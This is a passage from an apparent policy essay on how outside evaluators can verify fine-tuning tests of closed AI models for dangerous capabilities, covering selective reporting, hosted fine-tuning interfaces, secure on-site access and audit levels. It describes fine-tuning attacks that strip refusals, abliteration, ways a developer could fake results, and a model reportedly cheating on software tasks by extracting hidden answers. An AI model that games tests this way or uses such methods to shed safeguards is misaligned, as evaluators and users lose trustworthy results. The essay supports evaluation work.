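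An evaluator can compare the model's behaviour with the training logs, which record how the loss fell and how many examples the software processed. She might scatter twenty invented facts through the training file, such as the opening hours of a museum that doesn't exist, and ask the trained model about them. If it answers correctly only about facts from the first half of the file, the run probably stopped early. She can also run a positive control, a training job whose result she already knows. If a dataset raises comparable open models' scores on a harmless skill by 20 points, but raises the closed model's score by only 2 through the developer's interface, she has little reason to trust a null result from that interface.

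A dishonest developer could defeat these checks with some effort. The logs are text files that the developer writes, so it could falsify them. It could also train normally on harmless material but use a tiny learning rate whenever the data concerned pathogens, so that the control would succeed and the attack would fail. The evaluator could make this harder by choosing a control subject so close to the dangerous one that a filter would struggle to tell them apart. Cryptographic proofs of training are meant to show directly whether the developer ran the training it reported.

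Outside evaluators can also find errors by asking the developer follow-up questions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions about how it had trained Claude Opus 4. Anthropic first indicated, in what looks like an honest mistake, that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

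METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. By publication it had completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models. OpenAI's answers to a similar checklist for GPT-5 increased METR's confidence that its results weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). That confidence seems reasonable if the developer is trying to be accurate, but a developer willing to lie about a training run could presumably lie on a checklist too.

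### Selective reporting

A developer can mislead by leaving out some scores, even if every score it reports is correct. Suppose it makes ten attack runs, and the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 4 points. In a typical set of ten, the best run scores about 46 and the worst about 34.

| What the developer reports | Typical score | Points below the best run |
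|---|---|---|
| The best run | 46 | 0 |
| The best run, after omitting the top three | 41.5 | 5 |
| The average | 40 | 6 |
| The lowest run | 34 | 12 |

Reporting the lowest score understates the average by about 6 points and the highest score by about 12. If the warning line is 45, only the highest score crosses it. A worst-case estimate needs that score, because an attacker who makes ten attempts will keep the most dangerous model and delete the rest. The average is therefore misleading here, though it would be a fair summary in many experiments.

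The best run's score may also be partly luck. If half the variance comes from chance in the scoring and half from real differences between the trained models, the best model's true score is only about 3 points above average. Evaluators should therefore retest that model on new questions. They also need to know how many runs there were, since the best of 60 would typically score about 49.

In ordinary research, people are tempted to search for a striking result and hide the failures. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) addresses this with a template that requires researchers to disclose their pilot tests, including how many versions of a prompt they tried. Someone who tested fifteen prompts before choosing one hasn't necessarily done anything wrong, but readers should know. In a safety test, a developer instead gains from hiding successful attacks. The same disclosure would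 work there if it covered every training run, including those that crashed and those that engineers regarded as practice.

A plan registered in advance shows which runs the developer promised, but outsiders need a record of computer use to check that there were no others. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend compute accounting, which means tracking computing power to check that the company used it as described. If ten declared runs needed 5,000 chip-hours and the project used 9,000, the developer has to explain the other 4,000. But a fine-tuning run can use so little computing power compared with a frontier company's other work that it could easily go unnoticed in another project's compute budget.

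Evaluators who conduct the attack themselves know about all their own runs, but the developer may have found a better attack internally and not disclosed it. METR covered this possibility in its checklist for Anthropic by asking the company to confirm that METR's access and information were enough to match the highest performance anyone had seen internally.

### Scores and thresholds

Even with the right model and a full list of runs, the score may depend on a judgement about what counts as success. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that the model could complete in half its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours, with a very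 large margin of error, if the affected attempts were discarded. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

An outside evaluator can check such judgements without the weights, but she needs the raw transcripts. If she queries the model herself, she already has those transcripts. If the developer does the testing, she should choose which transcripts to read, because the developer could pick an unrepresentative sample. She can also use transcripts to find broken questions. OpenAI warns that missing files, unreliable tools and wrong answer keys are common enough to treat as a standard risk, and all of these can make a capable model look weak.

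Evaluators should keep their test questions secret from the developer. As *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* points out, a developer that knows the tests can change the model's behaviour on them without fixing the underlying problem. In a fine-tuning evaluation, it could train the model to fail those particular questions. Secrecy is difficult when every question passes through the developer's servers. Bucknall and colleagues cite the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test, who gave OpenAI's o3 model only a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one. Evaluators of a fine-tuned model can reduce the risk by using each set of questions only once.

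Deciding what the score means requires no access to the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state which scores would suggest that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they set those ranges before or after the test. In its example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60 percent, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence against expert-level skill in laboratory troubleshooting. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks for a publicly verifiable plan with a timestamp.

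For fine-tuning, the plan should also say which run the threshold applies to. With twenty runs, "below 60 percent" is ambiguous. Specifying that "the best of twenty runs scores below 60 percent on fresh questions" leaves much less room to choose an interpretation after seeing the results.

Registering a threshold in advance prevents a developer from changing it after seeing the scores. It doesn't help if the threshold was too lenient from the start, or if the attack was too weak to cross any threshold. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that no improvement in method removes the developer's conflict of interest, and that independent evaluators should judge whether the test's design could support the claim. METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard it is to stay independent when making that judgment. METR judged that the model was below OpenAI's critical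 threshold for self-improvement, but because its own measurement had failed, it relied partly on the general trend in AI capabilities and partly on scores that OpenAI had supplied.

### Repeating the test

The most familiar way to check an experiment is to repeat it. What this proves depends on who runs the repeat and on whose machines.

If the developer repeats its own test, it learns how much the results vary by chance. But if the dataset is broken, a second run with it will fail in the same way, and outsiders have no more reason to believe the second report than the first.

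An outsider who repeats the test through the developer's interface can catch many more problems, including scoring errors, missing instructions and some selective reporting. Suppose the developer publishes one score and the outsider makes five new runs with the same recipe. All five would beat the published score one time in six if it came from a single honest run, and two times in three if it was the lowest of ten. Five higher scores are therefore four times as likely under selective reporting, but this is far from proof. Both parties also use the same servers, so a substituted model or a throttled training run would affect the outsider's results too.

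Replicating the result on a separate copy of the model, on machines the developer doesn't control, removes that shared weakness. The evaluator, or someone she trusts, must hold the weights. She would know what training took place because she did it herself, and she could use methods like *API-TAIL* to check that her copy matches the public product. Different chips and software would still produce slightly different scores.

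Holding the weights therefore helps most with execution, and quite a lot with identity. It is unnecessary for interpretation and for measurement, where transcripts and secret questions are enough. It helps little with completeness. An evaluator with her own copy of the weights still can't see whether the developer made eleven runs and reported ten, although her own runs might show that the reported ones were suspiciously weak.

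### How much deception an audit should rule out

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels apply to audits of whole companies as well as single models. The researchers describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length and cost | What it can catch | What it can miss | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
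|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring failures | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any intentional concealment | Available |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Negligence; cherry-picked results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion | Possibly early 2027 |
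| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

Level 1 relies on black-box access, so auditors would not normally fine-tune the model. At level 2, auditors get grey-box access, repeat a sample of the company's internal tests, and compare statistical signatures of the audited and released models. This would catch most of the honest mistakes described above. But level 2 assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving its auditors, who could miss a secret fine-tuning run. Even level 3 auditors might miss one, because the example finding at that level covers only runs above an agreed size. At level 4, one example finding is that a company has kept to restrictions on fine-tuning for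 dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion.

A fair objection is that the top levels demand more than audits in other industries usually attempt. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes widely used rules for checking company accounts. Its *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, asks auditors for reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material fraud. It defines this as a high but not absolute level of assurance, and accepts that a properly conducted audit may miss some fraud. Auditors must investigate further if they have reason to doubt a document. A standard from Australia's auditing standards board (AUASB) lets them accept records as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise, and Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing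 and Assurance Standards and Guidance* notes that audits rarely involve authenticating documents. If investors rely on accounts checked this way, it seems odd to dismiss a fine-tuning test because a determined developer could have faked it.

The objection is reasonable, but accountants who doubt a document can often check it with a third party, such as the bank that holds the company's money, and AI evaluators mostly can't. If a developer trains a model in its own data centre, nobody else has a record of the run. A developer that rents its computers is easier to check, because the cloud company could confirm the hours it billed. The IAASB also warns that auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than by ordinary employees, because managers can alter records and override controls. An AI evaluator would likewise have to worry about fraud by the developer's managers.

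In practice, the disagreement is smaller than the table suggests. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Neither level is designed to defeat a determined liar. They would reserve the higher levels for the most worrying risks and for companies with strong incentives to cut corners. A null result used to clear a model for release despite concerns about biological weapons could meet both conditions.

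## Fine-tuning through an interface that the developer hosts

Developers have sold fine-tuning of closed models for years without giving customers the weights. Evaluators could run attacks through a privileged version of such a service, and the strength of those attacks would depend mostly on how much control over the training the developer gives them. Existing services differ widely in how much control they give customers.

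### The steps of a fine-tuning job

Two guides for paying customers, OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* and OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, describe a typical job:

1. The customer uploads a file with one training example per line. For supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI requires at least 10 examples and recommends starting with 50.
2. When the customer starts the job, software screens the file for harmful content. Training begins only if the file passes.
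3. OpenAI's servers train the model, which takes minutes or hours, and save checkpoints along the way.
4. Software tests the trained model's behaviour in 13 categories, including hate, violence and advice on illicit acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category was the problem.
5. A model that passes gets its own identifier, which the customer uses to send it questions. The weights stay with OpenAI.

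*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) includes the log of one such job, which trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 14,624 examples. Training took 42 minutes and the safety checks took another 13.

### What a privileged version has to switch off

Screening of the training data would probably block an evaluator who used the ordinary service. To find out whether a model could learn to help with a biological weapon, she needs to train it on examples of such help, which the screening software is meant to detect. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning through its Azure cloud, fails a job if the training data contains harmful content above a set severity, and lists the kinds of harm found.

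Providers can also reject harmless data. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer reported that OpenAI had rejected a file that broke no rules. Another complained that the same dataset was blocked a month later. These are only complaints, but evaluators who need to repeat a run with small changes can't work with a filter whose results might change.

The safety checks after training cause a worse problem, because they withhold the models on which an attack succeeded. Suppose an evaluator tries ten recipes and three of them remove the model's refusals. OpenAI's checks would probably block those three models, so she could test only the other seven. She could infer from the error messages that something had worked, but she couldn't measure the blocked models' capabilities.

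Developers may also adopt stricter screening. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent the training data and let it question the model before and after training. The agent rated the fine-tuning job's risk from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight published attacks, all of which basic content screening had missed, and on five harmless jobs, auditing each one 20 times. With the best set of tools, the agent detected 56.2 percent of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

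Those figures are imprecise because there were only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate means one false alarm. When the threshold allowed no false alarms, the detection rate with the same tools fell to 6.2 percent, although it was 45.3 percent with a smaller set of tools.

Even a 1 percent false-alarm rate would be a nuisance for a large service. If one job in a thousand is an attack, then out of 100,000 jobs the agent would catch about 56 of the 100 attacks and flag 999 harmless jobs. Only about one flagged job in 19 would be malicious. A developer could have people review the flagged jobs, but would still miss about 44 attacks. This is a reason to keep the strongest models off a public fine-tuning service, but it has little bearing on whether to offer them to a few evaluators whose identity and purpose the developer knows.

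For those evaluators, the developer would have to turn off:

- the screening of training and test files;
- the checks that block a trained model;
- any safeguard inside the training itself, such as safety examples that the developer mixes into the data;
- the filters on the trained model's inputs and outputs;
- automatic enforcement against the evaluator's account.

Fraser and colleagues, of the National Research Council Canada, did their study on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Partway through, OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because their safety test included requests for political persuasion. They couldn't resolve the matter before their deadline, so they dropped 10 of the test's 440 questions.

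Reinforcement learning may add another obstacle, because the grader is often a language model too, and it can't score a harmful answer that it refuses to read. For a similar reason, Egler and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 for their auditing agent, since safeguards made the stronger Claude Opus 4 refuse to engage with some of the material. An evaluator might therefore need a helpful-only grader as well as an unfiltered model to train.

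A developer that turns off these filters can still protect the endpoint by restricting who uses it, recording every command and limiting how much data leaves. If a research interface needs stronger security, Bucknall and Trager suggest that it could run separately from the commercial one, because the extra protection might slow the service for ordinary customers.

### Supervised training with a few settings

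The simplest interfaces accept a file of examples and let the customer change a few settings. OpenAI offers three: the number of passes through the data (epochs), the number of examples per update (batch size), and a multiplier for the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights. OpenAI keeps checkpoints only from the last three passes.

An evaluator can carry out several important attacks through a fine-tuning interface that the developer hosts. They can train away refusals, use correct demonstrations to recover an ability the model is hiding, or try to improve an ability by training on answers written by experts.

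She can also crudely imitate reinforcement learning. She samples many answers, uploads the best as training examples and repeats the process on the new model. OpenAI allows this because a job can start from a model that the customer has already trained. Greenblatt and colleagues ran 50 such rounds in their password experiments. If each round took 55 minutes, like the job in Fraser and colleagues' log, 50 rounds would take about two days, plus the time to generate and grade the answers.

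An evaluator using a supervised interface can't change the loss, so she can't add a penalty to keep training from damaging the model's general ability. She would have to mix ordinary examples into her data instead, which might not work. She also can't run abliteration, which requires access to the model's internal activity.

### Reinforcement learning with the evaluator's grader

For reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies the prompts and the grader, and OpenAI runs the rest of the process on its servers. The grader can be a comparison with a reference answer, a program, another model, or a combination of these.

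Reinforcement learning ought to be the best way to raise an ability in fields where answers are easy to check, but the limits of OpenAI's service ruled out some of the most important cases. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a 2025 essay that encouraged safety researchers to use the service, lists these limits. The service trained only one model, o4-mini, which had to complete each task in a single reply, without interacting with an environment. An attacker who wanted a better hacking agent would train it on practice computers, where it could try a command, read the result and try another. The service did not allow this kind of training, although hacking is perhaps the field where reinforcement learning is cheapest for an attacker.

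Customers couldn't use human graders either. An evaluator who needed a virologist to judge laboratory protocols would have had to use one of OpenAI's models instead. Grader programs ran in an isolated environment with no internet access and only certain software packages.

OpenAI also warns customers that reinforcement learning won't help with a task the model never succeeds at. The usual remedy is to train the model on some correct examples first. But OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* doesn't list o4-mini for that method, so customers couldn't apply both methods to the same model.

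Most of these restrictions are product decisions that a developer could relax for evaluators. But tests run on the service as sold would have been weak evidence that reinforcement learning couldn't make a model dangerous.

### Low-level training commands

Tinker, a service from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, gives customers much more control. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, the company explains that the customer writes the training program and runs it on an ordinary computer. The program sends short commands to the company's servers, which do the heavy computation. The main commands are:

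- `forward_backward`, which works out how to change the weights to reduce the loss on some data;
- `optim_step`, which makes the change;
- `sample`, which generates answers from the model as it currently stands;
- `save_state`, which saves progress.

An evaluator using these commands can decide what to do next after every update. She can stop when the model starts to lose general ability, replace a bad batch of data, or switch from supervised training to reinforcement learning.

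The evaluator can also keep the practice environment on her own machines. To train a hacking agent, her program would request the model's next command from the developer's server, run it on a practice computer, send back the result and repeat until the attempt ended. It would then specify which attempts to reinforce. The developer would see the text and the training signal but wouldn't need the grader's code. A human expert could also do the grading.

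Custom losses might seem to require the developer to run an outsider's code. Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss Functions* describes a way around this. Let θ stand for the model's weights and ℓ₁, ℓ₂, … for the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the tokens in the training data. If the loss L depends only on those log-probabilities, the chain rule from calculus gives

∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂ℓ₁)(∂ℓ₁/∂θ) + (∂L/∂ℓ₂)(∂ℓ₂/∂θ) + …

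The server sends the log-probabilities to the customer's computer, which calculates the derivative of the loss with respect to each one (∂L/∂ℓ₁, ∂L/∂ℓ₂ and so on) and sends the results back. The server uses them as weightings in a standard loss and obtains the same gradient as the custom loss would have produced. The customer can therefore train with a loss function that the server never runs, without needing the weights. The method takes 1.5 times as much computation as a built-in loss and up to three times as long. Fireworks AI's *Loss Functions* documents a command with the same name and purpose as Tinker's.

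This removes one practical objection to giving evaluators custom losses, which Charnock and colleagues class as white-box access, but it doesn't provide everything in that class. An evaluator could penalise a model for drifting from the original by comparing the probabilities that each gives to the same words, but couldn't use a loss that depends on the model's internal activity, because the server doesn't send that information.

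Tinker also trains only adapters. Thinking Machines Lab believes that adapters perform as well as full fine-tuning for many important uses, especially in reinforcement learning, but an evaluator might not want to rely on that for a worst-case test. Together AI's *API Reference* describes a server with similar commands that can train either an adapter or the full weights, so the restriction isn't inherent in this kind of interface.

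The table compares the attacks available at each level of control, assuming the developer has turned off its filters. The reinforcement learning column describes a service like OpenAI's.

| Attack | Supervised training with a few settings | Reinforcement learning with the evaluator's grader | Low-level commands, as in Tinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | Yes | Yes, if the model sometimes complies | Yes |
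| Recovering a hidden ability with correct demonstrations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Raising an ability with expert answers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Raising an ability through practice | Crudely, in repeated rounds | Yes, for single-reply tasks with an automatic grader | Yes, including tasks with many steps |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | No | Only if the developer offers both for the same model | Yes |
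| Training with a custom loss | No | No | Yes, if the loss uses only output probabilities |
| Abliteration and other internal edits | No | No | No |

A developer could add abliteration as another command and run it entirely on its own servers. Without that command, even an evaluator using something like Tinker could not test an attack that Kuo and colleagues found effective against several protected open models.

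### How well interfaces work for each kind of attack

Egler and colleagues review earlier work in which researchers removed refusals from closed models through commercial fine-tuning interfaces, despite the providers' screening. An unfiltered interface should make this easier, and supervised training with a few settings is probably enough. Evaluators have little need for their own copy of the weights for this kind of test.

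There is less evidence that an interface is enough to raise a model's expert ability, and much of it comes from companies selling the service. OpenAI reported in *Fine-tuning updates* that its customer Accordance had used reinforcement fine-tuning to improve a model's performance on tax and accounting work by 40 percent. That improvement is hard to judge without the starting score or the test questions.

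智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Thinking Machines Lab used reinforcement learning to train its new model, Inkling 2 Small, to analyse investments, using public records of companies' earnings calls. After 75 training steps, the model matched the previous model's score after 200, and it finished with a higher score.

These examples make it plausible that training through an interface can improve a model at specialised work. They don't establish that an evaluator could turn a model with moderate knowledge of virology into an expert this way, or that she would do as well as someone who holds the weights. Researchers could test whether she would do as well by using an open model. One team would fine-tune it through an interface while another, with the same data and budget, fine-tuned a copy on its own machines. If the two teams reached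 similar scores in several fields, evaluators could be much more confident in null results from an interface.

### Hidden settings and safeguards

Results from a commercial interface can be hard to interpret, as the GPT-4o-mini experiment shows. Fraser and colleagues first fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on ordinary questions and answers with no safety-related content. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests and counted how many the models fulfilled. In every case, the fine-tuned models fulfilled substantially more than the originals.

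Fraser and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's interface, using the same data, and got the opposite result. On average, the fine-tuned versions fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than the original.

GPT-4o-mini may itself have been more robust, or OpenAI may have protected it during training or filtered its answers afterwards. Fraser and colleagues suspected hidden safeguards but couldn't tell where they were. The interface offered "supervised fine-tuning" without specifying the method, and its largest batch size was 32, half what they used for the open models. They praised OpenAI for taking precautions but concluded that they couldn't say much about the direct effect of fine-tuning on this model's safety.

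Hidden safeguards are good for customers, but they could make a null result worthless to an evaluator studying the risk of model theft, because a thief would train the model without them. The count of fulfilled requests also did not capture how abusive the answers were. When the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini models complied with a request for hate speech, some of their answers were more abusive than anything the researchers saw from the original model.

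A developer could clear up most of this confusion by telling evaluators:

- which checkpoint the training starts from;
- whether training changes all the weights or only an adapter, and how large the adapter is;
- the optimisation method and the actual learning rate, since a multiplier of 1.0 means little without knowing the default;
- the length at which the software cuts off long examples;
- whether the developer adds, removes or changes any training data;
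- which safeguards act during training and which act on the finished model's inputs and outputs.

In 2023, Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers disclose the details of the fine-tuning procedure. They thought this information might not be very sensitive, because it doesn't necessarily reveal anything about the underlying model. With those details, evaluators could run nearly the same procedure on an open model and investigate if the results differed sharply.

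Low-level commands reduce how much the developer needs to disclose, because the evaluator chooses the loss, the data and the number of updates. She would still have to trust what the developer says about hidden filters and the starting checkpoint, unless secure hardware or a cryptographic proof could confirm that the job ran as she asked.

### What the interface reveals about the weights

Every interface reveals something about the model behind it, so the developer has to judge how much an evaluator could learn from output probabilities, gradients or a downloaded adapter.

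Output probabilities reveal some of the architecture. In its last step, a language model typically turns an internal list of numbers, h, into a score for every token in its vocabulary by multiplying it by a grid of weights, U:

z = Uh

If h has 8,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each set of scores contains 100,000 numbers that can vary in only 8,000 independent ways. Someone who collected slightly more than 8,000 complete sets could work out the length of h and reconstruct U, except for an unknown mixing of its columns. This would reveal trade secrets, but she would still be far from having a working copy of the model.

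An interface like Tinker's only needs to return the probabilities of tokens in the training data, which makes collecting complete sets of probabilities much slower. The amount of data returned also limits what an evaluator can learn. If she trains on 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, she receives 15 million probabilities, or 60 megabytes at four bytes each. A model of Inkling 2 Small's size, with 594 billion parameters, takes up about 1.2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. That is roughly 20,000 times as much data, so the probabilities can contain only a tiny fraction of the information in the weights.

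This limit doesn't protect everything of value. Bucknall and Trager point out that a competitor can cheaply improve its own model by training it on a stronger model's answers. But evaluators can also collect answers through an ordinary query interface, so fine-tuning access adds little to that risk.

Gradients are more sensitive. For a single token, the gradient for one weight matrix is the product of the matrix's input and an error signal. Anyone who sees this gradient can recover the input up to an unknown scale, and that input is part of the model's internal activity. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to this activity could approximately infer the weights without much difficulty. A full set of gradients also contains as many numbers as the model has weights, so the limit on the amount of data no longer offers any protection.

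A developer can let evaluators train with a custom loss without sending them the weight gradients, which are the most revealing numbers. Tinker's servers calculate and use these gradients without returning them.

An adapter reveals some information about the model, but less than the full weights would. A rank-16 adapter holds under 1 percent as many numbers as the 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix it modifies, so it can't contain the whole matrix. But the file reveals the size of every matrix it modifies and usually the number of layers in the model. Its contents also come from gradients, so they carry traces of the model's internal activity.

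The size argument gets weaker as the number of adapters grows. Together, 128 adapters of this size hold as many numbers as the original grid, and an evaluator who made sixty training runs would have nearly half that many. It is unclear whether anyone could use them to reconstruct useful weights, and doing so would probably be very difficult. A developer that wants to avoid that risk can keep the adapters on its own servers, since an evaluator can test the trained model without downloading them.

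### Who keeps the adapters

Tinker lets customers download what they have trained. This gives away nothing when the model is open, because anyone can already get the original weights. Deciding whether to allow such downloads is harder for the developer of a closed model.

An adapter from a successful attack is useless without the model it modifies. But a thief who had the adapter and later stole the model could load both and have the dangerous version at once, without finding a recipe or assembling expert data. The adapter therefore needs almost as much protection as the original weights, so an evaluator's office is a poor place to store it.

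However, the evaluator may need the adapter to be kept so that she can retest the model with new questions or let another group check her result. If the developer deletes it, nobody can examine the model behind the published score. Access may also end without deliberate deletion. OpenAI retires fine-tuned models together with the models they come from, and GPT-4o mini is due to shut down on January 14, 2027. After that, researchers won't be able to test the models that Fraser and colleagues trained.

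A reasonable compromise would be for the developer to store the adapter encrypted and the evaluator to hold part of the key, so that neither could use it alone. The evaluator could also keep a hash of the file to check later that the developer had loaded the right adapter, and they could agree on a date for deleting the adapter.

The training data needs similar protection, this time from the developer. An evaluator who uploads 2,000 expert answers about a dangerous subject gives the developer a copy of expensive and hazardous material. The developer could train its next model against those answers, as it could with leaked test questions. Low-level commands don't solve this, because the examples still pass through the developer's servers. Evaluators would need a rule that stops the developer from reusing their data, and probably some fresh data for each new model.

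### How much it would cost

People who follow AI safety disagree about whether fine-tuning access is expensive to provide. Sceptics point out that a developer may not immediately have efficient adapter training working for a new model. Without it, each trained version is a complete copy of the model. Sixty versions of a model with 594 billion parameters would take up about 71 terabytes, and each version under test would need its own expensive machines. With adapters, all sixty versions could share one copy of the model.

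Others reply that developers fine-tune their own models all the time, so they must already have most of the software. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) supports this by describing Tinker as the same kind of interface that frontier companies use internally. The company has a product to sell, but its description is plausible because many of its staff came from frontier companies.

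The computing itself looks affordable. Training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as reading it, and tests often need only a few thousand examples. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $17.42 to train GPT-4o-mini on one dataset and $37.95 on the other. At those prices, sixty runs would cost about $1,000 to $2,300.

Reinforcement learning costs more. OpenAI charged $100 per hour to train o4-mini in 2025. In a sample log from its guide, one of 20 steps took about 12 minutes, so the whole job would have taken roughly four hours and cost $400. Sixty such jobs would cost $24,000. A frontier model would be more expensive to train, and long hacking tasks would take more computing than short answers. Even at ten times the price, the total would be $240,000, well below the $1 million or more that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a level 2 audit of a company.

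Time may be a bigger constraint than money. According to *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, almost the smallest possible job took two hours, although the training should have taken about 20 minutes. Most of the rest went on starting up, checking the data and running the final safety checks, so turning off the checks would also make the work faster. At the default limit of four jobs a day, sixty jobs would take 15 days. Developers have given evaluators three weeks at most, which would leave little time to learn from the results.

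The engineering objection therefore seems stronger than the objection about computing costs, but mainly in a model's first weeks, when evaluators test it before release. A developer that wanted to offer this access would have to prepare the endpoint while still training the model.

### Access to the newest models in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service to the public. The company stopped accepting new customers on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 it cut off existing customers who hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs after January 6, 2027.

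The company never publicly offered fine-tuning for its current models, the GPT-6 family. One of the older models it did offer, o4-mini, was due to shut down on October 23, 2026, according to *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. In a post on Microsoft's blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) promised existing customers more time to train those two models, which date from 2024.

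Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Small on November 6, 2026, and offered training through Tinker while planning to publish the weights the following week, 智东西 reported. For those few days, outsiders could do low-level training on the company's newest model while only the company held the weights. This is a useful precedent for the technology, but the company had little to lose from a leak because it was about to publish the weights anyway. The offer also doesn't mean that the company allowed customers to train the model for dangerous tasks.

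OpenAI's withdrawal weakens the argument that evaluators should have fine-tuning access because paying customers have it. If customers can't fine-tune a model, the main attacker left to consider is someone who has stolen it or works inside the company. The withdrawal may also make access more expensive, because a developer without fine-tuning customers would have to maintain a secure outside interface for evaluators alone. But OpenAI's notice covers only its self-serve platform, so the company could still offer fine-tuning by private agreement.

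## Working inside the developer's secure premises

An evaluator who trains a model through an interface can use only the commands the developer has built. If she works on the developer's own machines, she can write new ones. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) calls this "de facto white-box" access, meaning she can run any process on the model without taking a copy.

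Two or three evaluators whom the developer has vetted might work in a guarded room at its office, after leaving their phones in a locker. The computers there connect to machines that hold a copy of the model, but not to the internet. The evaluators bring their training code and data on a drive, which security staff scan and copy in. They can't copy anything out themselves. At the end, a reviewer reads the scores, charts and notes they want to take away and releases whatever reveals no secrets.

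Evaluators could also work from their own office through a locked remote desktop. The screen shows the display of a computer in the developer's data centre, and the software blocks copying and downloading. This saves travel and makes a longer project easier, but nobody can stop an evaluator from photographing the screen, and a thief who steals an evaluator's login might get in. Attackers do target evaluators. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes fairly strict controls, including a list of the only programs that may run on staff computers, but METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

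### A broader attack and a greater risk of theft

On the developer's machines, an evaluator can run attacks that a service like Tinker doesn't allow. She can use abliteration, write a loss that depends on the model's internal activity, or train all the weights instead of an adapter. She can also combine methods, such as removing refusals and then training the model on expert answers.

Working on site also lets the evaluator verify more. She can hash the weights with her own program, confirm that training changed them, and watch the loss fall. A dishonest developer could still tamper with the machines, but it would have to fake the results of code it hadn't seen before, which is harder than swapping models behind an interface.

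Theft is easier on the premises than through an interface, which never gives the evaluator's program access to the weights. A program on the premises can read the weights and therefore copy them, so their safety depends on the barriers around the room and the network.

Evaluators also need software to run a frontier model across many chips, and that software may itself be a valuable secret. The developer can show it to them or spend time writing a simpler version, which may train more slowly. Either way, the evaluators will probably need help from the developer's engineers. Charnock and colleagues warn that wider access could strain developers' staff.

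### RUSI's ratings of the risks

The most detailed public assessment of these risks is RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). It draws on three workshops and a set of interviews, which together involved 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers. Google funded the project and has an interest in how much access evaluators get, but the recommendations don't simply favour developers. The first recommendation in RUSI's summary is that security concerns shouldn't impede safety-critical evaluation.

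Hurel and colleagues identify seven categories of risk, plus weaponisation as a possible outcome. They rate each type of access as high risk if it is a primary means of carrying out the attack, and medium if it meaningfully helps. These are their ratings for reading and changing a model's internals:

| Risk | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction (learning enough to build a similar model) | Medium | Not rated |
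| Model manipulation, such as planting a backdoor | Not rated | High |
| Jailbreak or other safety bypass | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence (access that outlasts its purpose) | Not rated | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | High |

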